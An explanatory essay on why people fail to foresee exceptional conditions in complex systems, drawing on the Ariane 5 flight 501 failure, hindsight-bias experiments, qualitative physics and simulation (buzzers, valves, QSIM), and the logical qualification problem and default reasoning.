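# Failure to Anticipate Exceptional Conditions When Reasoning about Complex Systems

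## What people leave out when they picture a system at work

Failure to anticipate exceptional conditions is an error of prediction in which someone pictures a machine, project or organisation running as intended and leaves out a circumstance or side effect that changes the result. Cognitive psychologists study the error as a limit of imagination and judgement. Logicians encounter it when they ask which assumptions a reasoner may make without checking, and safety engineers have built procedures to catch it. A 1996 rocket accident is a useful first example because it involved several forms of the error and an official inquiry recorded in detail what the engineers had and had not considered.

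### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, carrying the four Cluster research satellites. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent inquiry board under Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to one number in the guidance software.

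Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference systems, which sense the rocket's movements and compute its attitude. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup. Their software was practically unchanged from the older Ariane 4. Part of it aligns the unit before launch and has no use after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, keeping this function running meant that if controllers halted the countdown in its last seconds, they could restart without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the programme kept it for commonality.

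The function computed a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4's path, the value could not get that high during the first 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, the value exceeded the limit, the conversion raised an exception (a signal that an operation has failed), and the backup unit shut down. The backup was a copy of the active unit and shared its design faults, so the active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that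 had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

Retellings often get two details wrong. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the computer scientist Gérard Le Lann (1996) writes that the backup stopped 72 milliseconds before the active unit, but in the Board's account 72 milliseconds is the length of a data cycle. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, write that the exception went uncaught because it had no handler. The conversion did lack protection, but the Board found that the unit detected the exception and then followed its specification, which required it to report the failure, store the context and stop the processor. Whoever wrote that rule had random hardware faults in mind, and for those it makes sense to stop and switch to a working backup. No test had run this error-handling code on an Ariane 5 flight profile.

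The engineers had considered overflow. They checked every operation that could raise an exception, found seven variables at risk, and protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because the computer's workload was capped at 80% and because they thought these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

### System, model and ordinary course

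A system is a set of parts that act on one another and on their surroundings. To predict what a system will do, people use a mental model, an internal picture of its parts and how they interact. The Board describes the model that prevailed in the Ariane programme, in which hardware breaks at random, one unit at a time, and software is assumed to be correct until someone shows that it is not.

The ordinary course is the sequence of events when every part works and conditions are those the designer or planner had in mind. For the alignment software, it was an Ariane 4 launch. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) notes that the software's developers wrote it for a physical environment with well-defined ranges of flight parameters. An exceptional condition is a state of the system or its surroundings outside the ordinary course.

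An exceptional condition need not be rare. Nothing unusual happened to flight 501 before the units stopped. De Dalmau and Gigou report in *Ariane-5*, an ESA review of the flight data, that the rocket was slightly slower than predicted, at Mach 0.53 instead of 0.56 after 30 seconds. Any Ariane 5 on its planned path would have run into the same limit, so the velocity was exceptional only relative to the assumptions that came with the software.

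An unmodelled interaction is an effect that the model leaves out, either of one part on another or of the surroundings on a part. Flight 501 had at least two. The rocket's trajectory affected a function whose mathematics assume that the rocket is standing still at a known position, and one computer's diagnostic output affected the steering through a second computer.

A good record and a check of the software against its specification, two common sources of reassurance, were no help against a gap of this kind. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) counts 113 successful Ariane 4 launches and three failures between 1988 and 2003, but a record like that applies only to similar conditions, and Ariane 5 flew a considerably different path. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) points out that if the specification does not allow for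 a larger value, no amount of checking against it will reveal the problem.

### Omission, underweighting and accepted risk

People say "they never saw it coming" about three different situations. Those involved may never think of a condition (omission). They may think of it but give it too little weight (underweighting). Or they may judge it correctly and go ahead anyway (accepted risk), in which case a bad outcome is not evidence of a bad prediction. Flight 501 arguably involved all three, at different levels of the project.

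The project partners agreed to leave data on Ariane 5's new trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial units, and the Board found that nobody had realised the possible implications of running the alignment software during flight. An omission in a written prediction is hard to spot because there is no sentence to disagree with. A reader can, however, look for a limit or performance figure given without the conditions under which it holds. The specification of the inertial units listed no operational restrictions, and the Board thought that such a list should be compulsory for every mission-critical device.

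The engineers underweighted overflow of the horizontal bias, in that they identified the possibility and dismissed it. Jézéquel and Meyer defend them on the grounds that the analysis was right for Ariane 4 and that a program that checked for every impossible event would never get any work done. The second point is fair, but the first is too generous. The conclusion held for Ariane 4, but apparently not because anyone had done the calculation, since the Board found no evidence that any trajectory data had been used to analyse the unprotected variables. In written records, underweighting appears as a named condition followed by a short reason for dismissing it, such as "physically limited" or "large margin". A reader can ask where the reason came from, but that was difficult here because the source code contained no direct reference to a justification and the volume of documentation made the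 assumption hard for outside reviewers to see.

The decision to put Cluster on a maiden flight comes closest to an accepted risk. A document that accepts a risk names the condition, indicates how likely it is, and records what the decision makers expect in return. Cavallo reconstructs the decision from ESA's minutes in *The Selection of the Ariane-5 Test Flight for Cluster's Launch*. In 1985, Cluster and a sister mission were expected to cost more than 700 million accounting units, including launches, but the ceiling was 400 million. ESA expected that a free place on an Ariane 5 test flight would still cost about 20 million. The Director General objected in 1986 to the risk of flying on a test launch. By then, 4 of 18 Ariane launches had failed. The committees knew that launches fail, but they looked for another free launcher, found none, and went ahead.

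Cavallo concludes that the choice was well founded, but he worked in the directorate that made it and published two months after the loss, so the minutes are better evidence than his conclusion. They show that the programme committee approved the launch plan in July 1988 without mentioning the risk again, and that some of the scientists came to prefer the very first flight because they thought an enormous effort would go into making it succeed. People can come to underweight a risk they have accepted in this way if nobody restates the odds.

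Which of the three problems a prediction has affects how to improve it. Searching for more conditions helps only if one has been left out, and people can't better estimate the effect of a condition they haven't identified.

### The objection from hindsight

All of this comes from people who knew that the rocket had exploded. The main objection to any claim that somebody failed to anticipate something is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened.

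Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) measured how much being told an outcome makes it seem more likely, in three experiments with students in Israel. The students read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. One group read the passage alone. Four other groups each read it with an added sentence stating that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, so three of these groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome. Readers without an ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised the estimates. Readers without an ending gave a Gurkha victory 21.3%, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38.4%. In all 24 such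 comparisons, readers gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had occurred, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Measured in odds, the increase was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely to readers without an ending, so the effect is probably especially strong when people review a freak accident.

The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who believed the British had won rated this as highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it rather irrelevant.

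Fischhoff's other two experiments are evidence against the view that the readers were only learning from the outcome. The fact that something happened does provide some evidence that it was likely, and Fischhoff grants that nobody can say what the right probability was for a one-off event. But when he told 80 students an outcome and asked them to respond as they would have without knowing it, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than uninformed readers did. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, a task close to what an accident investigator does, and the excess was 8.7 points. Neither figure differs significantly from the earlier 10.8 points.

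These numbers are famous, but it is unclear how far to trust them because the replications disagree. The entry for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in the replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of 0.12 in an exploratory analysis. Pinto (2024) reported the other failure in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two may not be independent. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. It is therefore reasonable to believe in the bias, but not to correct for it by simply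 subtracting 10.8 points from a judgement made in hindsight. The review adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it.

### A fair test

If people cannot reliably say how likely an event looked beforehand, reviewers would do better to ask whether those involved could have found the condition with what was known at the time. They could have found it only if the relevant facts were available to them and a method already in use would have led from those facts to the condition. Reviewers can check much of this in records.

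Fischhoff's relevance ratings show how hindsight bias can return, because reviewers who know the outcome also use it to pick out the relevant facts. It should therefore be possible to state the method without mentioning the condition. An engineer could have written "Run every reused unit through the new rocket's planned flight" in 1990, but only the explosion could have prompted the advice "Check whether the horizontal bias exceeds 32,767."

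Flight 501 passes this test fairly easily. The programme knew the Ariane 5 trajectory and simulated it many times, with software models standing in for the two inertial units. The 16-bit limit was also on record, though Jézéquel and Meyer say it was in an obscure part of a document. Engineers could have checked a real unit by feeding it simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation, and the Board states that this would have exposed the failure. The programme had planned to include the real units in its full simulations but reversed the decision in 1992, arguing among other things that the units were already considered fully qualified and that the test signals would be too imprecise. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still considered the omission a definite risk. After the accident, investigators ran the software on a computer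 with the recorded trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events.

The case that reading the code would have revealed the fault is weaker. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview of the debate among computer scientists, holds that an explicit inspection would have caught the problem. The Board conceded that such errors are hard to detect in a review that covers thousands of potential failures. Only three variables were unprotected, but someone would have needed a reason to recheck them.

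The problem could have been found, but that does not mean a particular person was at fault. The supplier built the units to specification, and the decision about the trajectory data was a joint one. Le Lann rejects the Board's diagnosis of software errors and locates the fault in how the programme captured its assumptions about the environment. He also says that nobody can blame the system engineers, because the proof-based methods that would have exposed such faults had only recently emerged. This excuses the engineers for not using his method, but it does not apply to the ground test, which needed no new theory.

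### Where a prediction can lose a condition

Forecasting how a rocket like Ariane 5 will fly takes several steps, and the forecaster can overlook a condition at any of them. The forecaster first pictures the parts and works out what they do. Since nobody can check everything, the forecaster then chooses, often tacitly, what to assume, such as that the rocket stands still while its instruments align. The next step is to list what can go wrong and, for anything still to be built, estimate how long the work will take. Parts that each meet their specification can still interfere with one another, so the forecaster has to look for interactions, and then use a set procedure to search for anything missed in the earlier steps. The forecaster also has to reserve some probability for problems that even this search does not find. All these steps are harder when the system searches for its own solutions,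 because no designer has specified a normal course of operation for the forecaster to picture.

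## Picturing how a simple device works

An electric door buzzer contains a power source, a coil, a spring and a metal arm called the clapper, which also acts as a switch. While the clapper rests against its contact, current flows through the coil and turns it into a magnet. The magnet pulls the clapper off the contact, which breaks the circuit. The coil then loses its magnetism, the spring returns the clapper to the contact, and the cycle starts again. The rapid opening and closing of the switch makes the noise.

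Most people can replay this sequence in their heads after hearing it once. In the early 1980s, Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto asked what a person would have to do to work it out from the parts and the wiring alone. Their work belongs to qualitative reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that predicts how physical systems behave from descriptions such as "rising" or "high" instead of exact numbers. Their work is useful to anyone who has to make a prediction because it separates identifying the possibilities from the later step of picturing how one of them unfolds.

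### From parts to behaviour

The mental replay depends on earlier steps, which *Some Issues On Mechanistic Mental Models* (de Kleer and Brown, 1982) analyzes using the buzzer as an example. The reasoner starts with the device topology, which describes the parts and how they connect but not what the buzzer does. The reasoner also has a general description of each type of part, covering everything that part could do in any device. For example, a switch can be open or closed, and a coil can carry current or not.

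Envisioning means inferring the device's behaviour from this structure. The reasoner has to work out which of each part's possible behaviours actually occurs, and the parts constrain one another. In the buzzer, the switch's state depends on the clapper's position, which depends on the coil's pull, which depends on the switch. Envisioning produces a causal model, which describes how the parts bring about the device's behaviour by acting on one another. Running the model means stepping through it to produce one specific chain of events, each caused by the one before.

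Running a causal model feels easy because envisioning has already determined which event causes which, and in what order. Someone who runs the buzzer model does not have to prove that the clapper will move, which is why De Kleer and Brown call the sense of simplicity deceptive. People can also learn a finished model from a manual or a colleague and run it without having done the inference. The usual spoken explanation of a buzzer links each event to the previous one but gives no reason for the link, so a listener cannot tell whether the speaker worked it out or memorised it. A fluent account of how a system works is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has considered how else it might work.

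### Coil against spring

The usual explanation does not address whether the coil or the spring pulls harder on the clapper. They pull in opposite directions, and the topology does not determine which force is greater. The device is therefore underdetermined, meaning that its description fits more than one behaviour. If the coil is stronger, the clapper lifts, the circuit breaks and the device buzzes. If the spring is stronger, the clapper stays put, the switch remains closed, and the device stays silent while current flows through the coil.

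De Kleer and Brown call this an impasse. The reasoner gets past it by assuming that the coil is stronger and working out the consequences, then doing the same for the opposite assumption. The causal model then contains two accounts of the buzzer, and the reasoner needs something other than the buzzer's structure to choose between them. In a companion paper, *Foundations of Envisioning*, de Kleer and Brown (1982) suggest that the reasoner might use knowledge of the device's purpose or of how it is known to work.

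Most people presumably reason that because the device was sold as a buzzer, the coil must pull hard enough to overcome the spring. This is a sensible inference about a new buzzer, but it can lead them to overlook an exceptional condition, because the silent branch describes a buzzer with a weak battery or a spring that is too stiff. Someone who keeps both branches, along with the assumption that separates them, knows what to check when the buzzer stops working. If they drop the silent branch, they will not find it again by rerunning the model.

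The silent branch belongs in the analysis because the same wiring diagram fits many physical buzzers with different batteries and springs. De Kleer and Brown propose two standards for a correct prediction. The stricter one requires that every device in this class behave in one of the predicted ways and that each predicted behavior occur in some device in the class. An analysis that predicted only buzzing would fail that standard.

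A qualitative description can be ambiguous because it leaves out magnitudes or because it doesn't specify which of two events happens first. Ambiguity can also arise because some knowledge is hard to express as cause and effect. An engineer knows that a pump neither creates nor destroys fluid, but this is a constraint on the pump, not an event that triggers another. A model made only of cause-and-effect rules cannot use this constraint, so it leaves open possibilities that the engineer could rule out.

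De Kleer and Brown also remark that it is surprisingly hard to build a mental model that can predict the consequences of "events not considered during the creation of the model", though their paper does not count how often such models fail. A model built by careful envisioning can predict the effects of some events its builder never thought of, because its descriptions of the parts cover more than the device's normal operation. For example, if the clapper rusts in place against its contact, the descriptions of the coil and the switch are enough to work out that the current will keep flowing. A memorised sequence doesn't help here, because its next step requires the clapper to move.

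### No function in structure

The descriptions of the parts can explain how a device works only if they don't already assume that it does. Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, therefore propose the rule "no function in structure", which forbids the description of a part to presuppose that the whole device works. Their example is a light switch. "If the switch is on, current flows" is true of the switches in most offices but false of switches in general. If two switches are wired in series and only one is closed, no current flows. A correct description is that current flows if the switch is closed and there is a voltage to drive it.

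The faulty version describes the switch together with a live supply and an otherwise complete circuit, although it sounds like a fact about the switch alone. A prediction based on it therefore cannot show what happens when one of these other conditions is missing. Brown and de Kleer explain this mistake well. People can hardly think about what a part does without imagining it inside a device that supports it, and the features of that device then influence their description. They add a rule of locality, which says that the description of one part may not refer to any other specific part. "The spring returns the clapper when the coil switches off" breaks this rule, while "the spring pushes back when something bends it" does not.

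The Ariane 5 engineers made the same mistake with the horizontal bias. They treated its safe range as a property of the inertial unit itself, but the range depended on the unit being aboard an Ariane 4.

Brown and de Kleer admit that nobody can follow their rule fully. Even a description that gave the position of every molecule would rest on some assumption that matters for some behaviour. They therefore allow what they call class-wide assumptions, which are simplifications that the analyst states openly and applies to a whole class of devices. An analyst of hydraulic devices might ignore turbulence at the valve seat, the compressibility of the fluid, and anything that happens too briefly to matter. Under the revised rule, the description of a part may make only those assumptions about a particular device that the analyst makes about the whole class.

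Writing down assumptions makes them easier to find, but it does not make them true. For example, ordinary circuit analysis treats two wires as separate, but if they run close together, the analyst may have to model them as a single transmission line. A fault can also force a device into a fundamentally new mode of operation, where the usual simplifications no longer hold. Brown and de Kleer want assumptions written down so that someone can check whether the model still applies when something unexpected happens. They leave open how a reasoner should choose its default assumptions.

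### Reasoning with signs

De Kleer and Brown tested their ideas by writing a program, ENVISION, which they report having run successfully on hundreds of examples. ENVISION describes each change by its sign, with + for an increase, − for a decrease, 0 for no change and ? for an unknown. Adding two changes gives the following results.

| One change | Other change | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | + |
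| + | 0 | + |
| − | − | − |
| − | 0 | − |
| + | − | ? |

The last row shows the coil and the spring again. Adding an increase to a decrease could give a net increase or a net decrease, because the signs don't show how large each change is.

A valve shows how the method works in practice. Let P be the pressure across the valve, A the area open to flow and Q the flow, with dP, dA and dQ for changes in each. De Kleer and Brown describe the valve by the equation

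A·dP + P·dA − dQ = 0

Since the area is always positive, and the pressure is positive in normal use, neither affects the sign of the term it multiplies. This leaves

dP + dA − dQ = 0

If someone opens the valve wider and the flow stays the same, dA is + and dQ is 0, so dP must be −, meaning the pressure across the valve has fallen. But if the flow also rises, dP equals dQ minus dA, which is one increase minus another, so the pressure may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

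This matters most in devices with feedback, such as a pressure regulator. In De Kleer and Brown's English version of ENVISION's explanation, when the supply pressure goes up, more fluid flows through the valve and the output pressure rises. The higher output pressure makes a diaphragm begin to close the valve, so the output pressure rises much less than it otherwise would have.

In *Reservations about Qualitative Models*, Hollan and Hutchins object that this ending does not follow from the analysis. They had worked on Steamer, a training system for operators of ships' steam plants, and knew that a regulator with the wrong settings can overshoot, correct too far the other way and keep oscillating, which engineers call hunting. They are right that signs alone cannot distinguish a regulator that hunts from one that settles down. They suspect that de Kleer and Brown broke their own rule here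 and used their knowledge that regulators regulate to decide the outcome. If so, even the people who proposed the rule missed a possible outcome because they knew what the device was for.

### Processes and thresholds

Signs also leave out thresholds. *Qualitative Process Theory* (Forbus, 1984) points out that an analysis by signs can establish that the water in a kettle on a lit stove gets hotter, but not that it will boil. The theory describes a quantity by how it compares with others that matter, such as the temperature of the water relative to its boiling point. Changes come from processes such as heat flow, boiling and motion, which start or stop when one of these comparisons changes. Heat flows while the stove is hotter than the water, and boiling starts when the water reaches its boiling point. If the container is sealed, it may also explode.

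Kenneth Forbus developed the theory after an earlier approach had failed. In 1980 he was also working on Steamer, and in *Qualitative process theory*, Forbus (1993) recalls using de Kleer's methods to build a demonstration of one reducing valve in two weeks. The demonstration was a great success, but he then spent two months on other parts of the steam plant and produced mostly failures. Signs alone gave too little information when he had to compare one quantity with several others. Some of the explanations reversed cause and effect, such as one in which extra heat caused the amount of material to drop. The processes that engineers use to explain a steam plant also crossed the boundaries between components. This last problem is probably the most relevant to exceptional conditions, because an analyst who works through a list of parts will tend to look for trouble inside each part, while heat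 spreads from one part to another.

Forbus also gives an example of how an unmodelled interaction arises. Someone building a clock in a basement looks at which pieces touch one another, or will touch once they move, and ignores the furnace in the corner. This is reasonable, since things affect each other only through some kind of contact and the furnace is across the room. But the furnace will matter if its thermostat sticks and it explodes, so by ignoring it the builder has in effect predicted that it won't affect the clock.

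Process theory does not remove this problem. It assumes that every change, apart from what people do, comes from the processes in the model. Forbus (1988) notes that a program based on the theory has to assume that what it has found so far is complete (a closed-world assumption) and update that assumption during the simulation, because things such as liquid in a container can appear or disappear.

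### What QSIM guarantees

Benjamin Kuipers (1986) proved that if the model given to his program, QSIM, is a simplified version of a differential equation, QSIM will describe every behaviour that the equation allows.

*Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 2001) illustrates the method with two tanks, A and B, joined by a thin channel. Tank A starts full and tank B empty. The model's only assumptions are that more water in a tank means more pressure, that a larger pressure difference means a faster flow, and that the total amount of water stays the same. It does not include the size or shape of either tank.

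QSIM describes each quantity by its position among a few landmark values, such as zero and the tank's capacity, and by whether it is rising, steady or falling. At each step, the program lists every value that a smoothly changing quantity could take next. It deletes the combinations that contradict the model's equations or one another, and each remaining combination is a possible next state. The program repeats this to build a tree of possible histories. The tanks have three possible histories. The water may level out with both tanks partly full or at the moment when B is exactly full. In the third history, B overfills and bursts, and A drains empty.

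*Qualitative simulation* (Kuipers, 1993) explains that the guarantee holds because QSIM proposes every transition that could really happen and removes only impossible ones, so all the real ones remain. An ordinary numerical simulation lacks this guarantee because it needs exact values and produces a single history. An engineer who simulated the tanks with a large tank B would see the water reach a steady level, and might never think of a burst.

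The drawback is that QSIM also predicts some behaviours that no real system described by the model could show, which Kuipers calls spurious. He found the problem when he simulated a simple oscillator by hand, equivalent to a weight on a spring without friction. After one full cycle, the simulation branched into growing, steady and shrinking swings, although only steady swings fit the equation. *The Limits of Qualitative Simulation* attributes such errors to the local point of view of the algorithms, which check each step against the next and so can't detect that the swing has gained energy from nowhere. Later versions compare the energy over a whole stretch of behaviour and remove many of the spurious branches. No simulator can remove all of them for every model written in QSIM's language and still keep the guarantee.

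Spurious branches waste the time of anyone reading the results and can hide real faults. *Process monitoring and diagnosis* (Dvorak and Kuipers, 1991) describes Mimic, a program that uses QSIM to follow a working plant and compares sensor readings with predictions. In the paper's example, a water heater's lower heating element has failed, and the readings come from a numerical simulation. Someone runs a bath, cold water enters the tank, and the heating switches on. At 2.7 minutes the water has cooled to 57.1°C, faster than it would in a healthy heater, so Mimic replaces the healthy model with two others, one for each heating element that might have failed. The tap closes at 3 minutes. By 13 minutes the water has warmed to 60°C, which is too hot for a heater with a failed upper element, so only the correct diagnosis remains.

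Dvorak and Kuipers claim that this kind of model ensures nobody overlooks a hazardous but infrequent behaviour. The limitations they list for the program undercut this claim, since a real fault could go undetected if its symptoms happened to match a spurious behaviour. Mimic also assumes that new faults appear one at a time, because checking every combination would take too long. Dvorak and Kuipers concede that an explosion or a cascade of failures may violate this assumption.

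But the claim is too strong mainly because QSIM's guarantee covers only what is in the model. Kuipers states that every model embodies a closed-world assumption, which excludes whatever its builder does not include. Tank B can burst only because he wrote a line into the model for what happens when the water passes B's capacity. Without that line, the simulated water could rise past the limit as if the tank had no top. The channel between the tanks can never clog, because the model contains nothing that could clog it. For simplicity, the water heater example allowed only for defective heating elements, so a stuck thermostat would have had no matching model.

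This limited guarantee is still useful. If a program has worked out everything that follows from a model, a reviewer doesn't need to check whether the analyst followed each branch to its end and can concentrate on whether the model includes the right things.

### How people do it

No one reasons like QSIM, and Brown and de Kleer say they want a physics rather than a psychological account, so their theory is better read as a standard to compare people with. Hollan and Hutchins argue that human reasoning is richer than the theory in one respect, because people use rough magnitudes as well as signs. For example, a driver judges whether speeding up will be enough to pass the car ahead before an oncoming truck arrives. Human reasoning is less disciplined in another respect, because people normally break the rule against function in structure. Experts explaining a steam valve start by assuming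 that it is either working properly or malfunctioning, and they describe its settings relative to the correct ones. This evidence comes from observation and the Steamer project, not from a controlled experiment, but it is consistent with the way the silent buzzer is overlooked.

In *Mental Animation* (1992), the psychologist Mary Hegarty studied how people run a model. She showed them static diagrams of pulley systems and asked them to judge statements about how a given part would move when someone pulled the rope, while she recorded response times and eye movements. People took longer and made more mistakes when the part was further along the chain of causes. They looked mostly at that part and the ones before it in the chain. They seem to have worked out the motion one component at a time, rather than picturing the whole mechanism moving at once. They could also reason backward from effect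 to cause, but found it harder. This is a problem for anyone looking for exceptional conditions, because answering "What could make this fail?" requires reasoning backward.

People also overestimate how much they understand. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings of how well people knew facts, procedures or the plots of films fell much less or not at all, so the participants were not just overconfident about everything. The illusion was stronger for devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. This would make sense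 if people mistake being able to picture a device in motion for knowing why it moves.

However, a lower rating is only an indirect measure of ignorance. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they discovered a gap in their knowledge, and others because the task showed them how detailed an explanation the researchers wanted. The comparison with procedures and plots makes the second possibility less likely but does not rule it out.

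Studies have found the same drop in ratings outside mechanics. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that asking people to explain how a political policy works lowered their ratings of how well they understood it and made their views more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated this work in 2021 in preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people. Participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but their views were no less extreme. People who lose confidence in an explanation therefore may not change the prediction that rests on it.

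In *The Science of Cycology* (2006), Rebecca Lawson tested what people know about bicycles rather than how well they think they know it. She asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to an unfinished sketch, and to pick out the correct arrangement from several drawings. Many ran the chain around both wheels, which would stop the front wheel from turning to steer. Experienced cyclists made fewer mistakes but still made some, and so did people who had a real bicycle in front of them during the test. These people had the topology wrong, and careful envisioning cannot make up for that, because they would be working out the behaviour of a different machine.

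### Why the ordinary course is usually enough

People with a mistaken picture of a bicycle can still ride one to work, partly because someone else has done the envisioning for them. Similarly, the designer of a buzzer chose a coil strong enough to overcome the spring, and buzzers that fail in the first week don't stay on the market for long. The owner of a mass-produced device can therefore usually correctly assume that it works.

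The devices themselves are also easy to reason about. The buzzer has so few parts that a person can follow the whole chain of causes without losing track, and its structure leaves only one comparison undecided. Each further undecided comparison could double the number of branches to follow. The buzzer also has few states, since the clapper is either against its contact or away from it. Someone who has observed the device both buzzing and silent has seen most of what it can do.

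Being able to see how a device's parts connect also helps, but only if people look. Lawson's participants did better with a bicycle in the room, while Rozenblit and Keil found the greatest overconfidence about devices with many visible parts. Vaguely remembering having seen a mechanism may be worse than knowing that it is hidden, because people who think they remember it see no reason to check.

Quick feedback probably does the most to make up for a poor model. Hollan and Hutchins point out that operators can often find the correct setting of a device without knowing its numerical value, by making a rough guess, watching what happens and adjusting. Operators find out that the gain is too high by seeing the system hunt, even though the rule "If the gain is too high, the system will hunt" sounds like a prediction. Trial and error works as long as the device behaves properly at some setting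 and a wrong guess does little harm. Anyone who is mistaken about a door buzzer finds out within a second of pressing the button and can try again. The Ariane 5 programme gave up this kind of feedback when it decided against the ground test.

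## Deciding which conditions to take for granted

Brown and de Kleer wanted analysts to write their assumptions down but left open how to choose them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had faced the same question in the 1970s. He was trying to express common knowledge in formal logic so that a program could use it to work out what to do, and he found it hard to state even how a boat can be used to cross a river.

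### The qualification problem

*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) uses an old puzzle as an example. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle does not explain what boats do, so the solver has to supply the rule that if things get into a boat at one point on the shore, and the boat goes to another point, and the things get out, then they will be at the second point.

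This rule is false because a rowboat may leak or have no oars. Adding those exceptions does not make it true, since a critic can always think of another. In McCarthy's example, the critic wants an exception for a hawk that drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. Nobody can list all the conditions under which an action has its usual effect. McCarthy named this the qualification problem.

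McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, describes a critic who proposes walking upstream to a bridge that nobody has mentioned. When the person posing the puzzle rules out bridges, the critic suggests a helicopter and then a winged horse. After hearing the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and later that a sea monster might swallow it. An unlisted condition can therefore provide an easier way to reach the goal or cause a plan to fail.

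In the best-known version of the problem, turning the key will not start a car if there is a potato in the tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith credit this observation to McCarthy in *Reasoning About Action II*. The car also needs fuel, a connected battery and sound wiring, and hardly anyone checks all of these before setting off.

The list of conditions for an action to succeed has no end, partly because each condition depends on others. A rowboat needs oars, but the oars must also be unbroken and fit the rowlocks. Conditions can also change after someone checks them. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, points out that even after a driver checks the tailpipe, it could become clogged while the driver walks to the front door and sits down.

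Exceptions also have exceptions. Ginsberg and Smith imagine a robot that moves blocks. It can usually move a block to a new place, except when another block already stands there. But if the two blocks are joined like a dumbbell, the second moves out of the way as the first arrives, so that exception no longer applies. The move still fails if a third block stands in the second one's path.

Ginsberg and Smith note that a reasoner may lack the vocabulary to express a condition, may be unable to write down every condition it can express, or may be unable to check all the conditions it has written down. They set aside the missing vocabulary and work on the other two problems. For a forecaster, though, missing vocabulary is probably the worst of the three, because no rule for handling exceptions can apply to an exception that the forecaster's model has no terms for.

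### Robots that think of everything

Even a complete list would not help a reasoner who had to go through all of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this in *Cognitive Wheels* with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but does not work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

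The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of whatever it plans to do. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. Their next model, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but its bomb also explodes while it sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

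These robots examine the effects of an action, while McCarthy's critic asks about its preconditions, but in both cases it takes time to decide that something is irrelevant. A reasoner that has to act must therefore leave most of what it knows unexamined.

Knowing the probabilities would not save R1D1. Dennett supposes that it knows the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997 and that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996. It still has to find the one fact that matters before time runs out. McCarthy similarly argues that people picture the normal river crossing before they consider sea monsters at all, so at that stage they cannot assign a sea monster a probability.

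### Default rules

Ordinary logic cannot represent an assumption that holds until evidence turns up against it, because ordinary logic is monotonic, which means adding a premise never removes a conclusion. As McCarthy explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a proof from a few premises is still a proof when more are added. If "the boat will get them across" followed from the statement of the puzzle, it would still follow after someone added that the boat has a hole in it.

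Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, adds rules that a reasoner may use only as long as nothing contradicts the result. The standard example is about birds:

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

The reasoner must know the part before the colon. The part between the colon and the slash must be consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts, and the part after the slash is the conclusion. Suppose the reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird. Nothing it knows rules out her flying, so it concludes that she flies. If it then learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, the rule no longer applies and the reasoner has to give up the conclusion.

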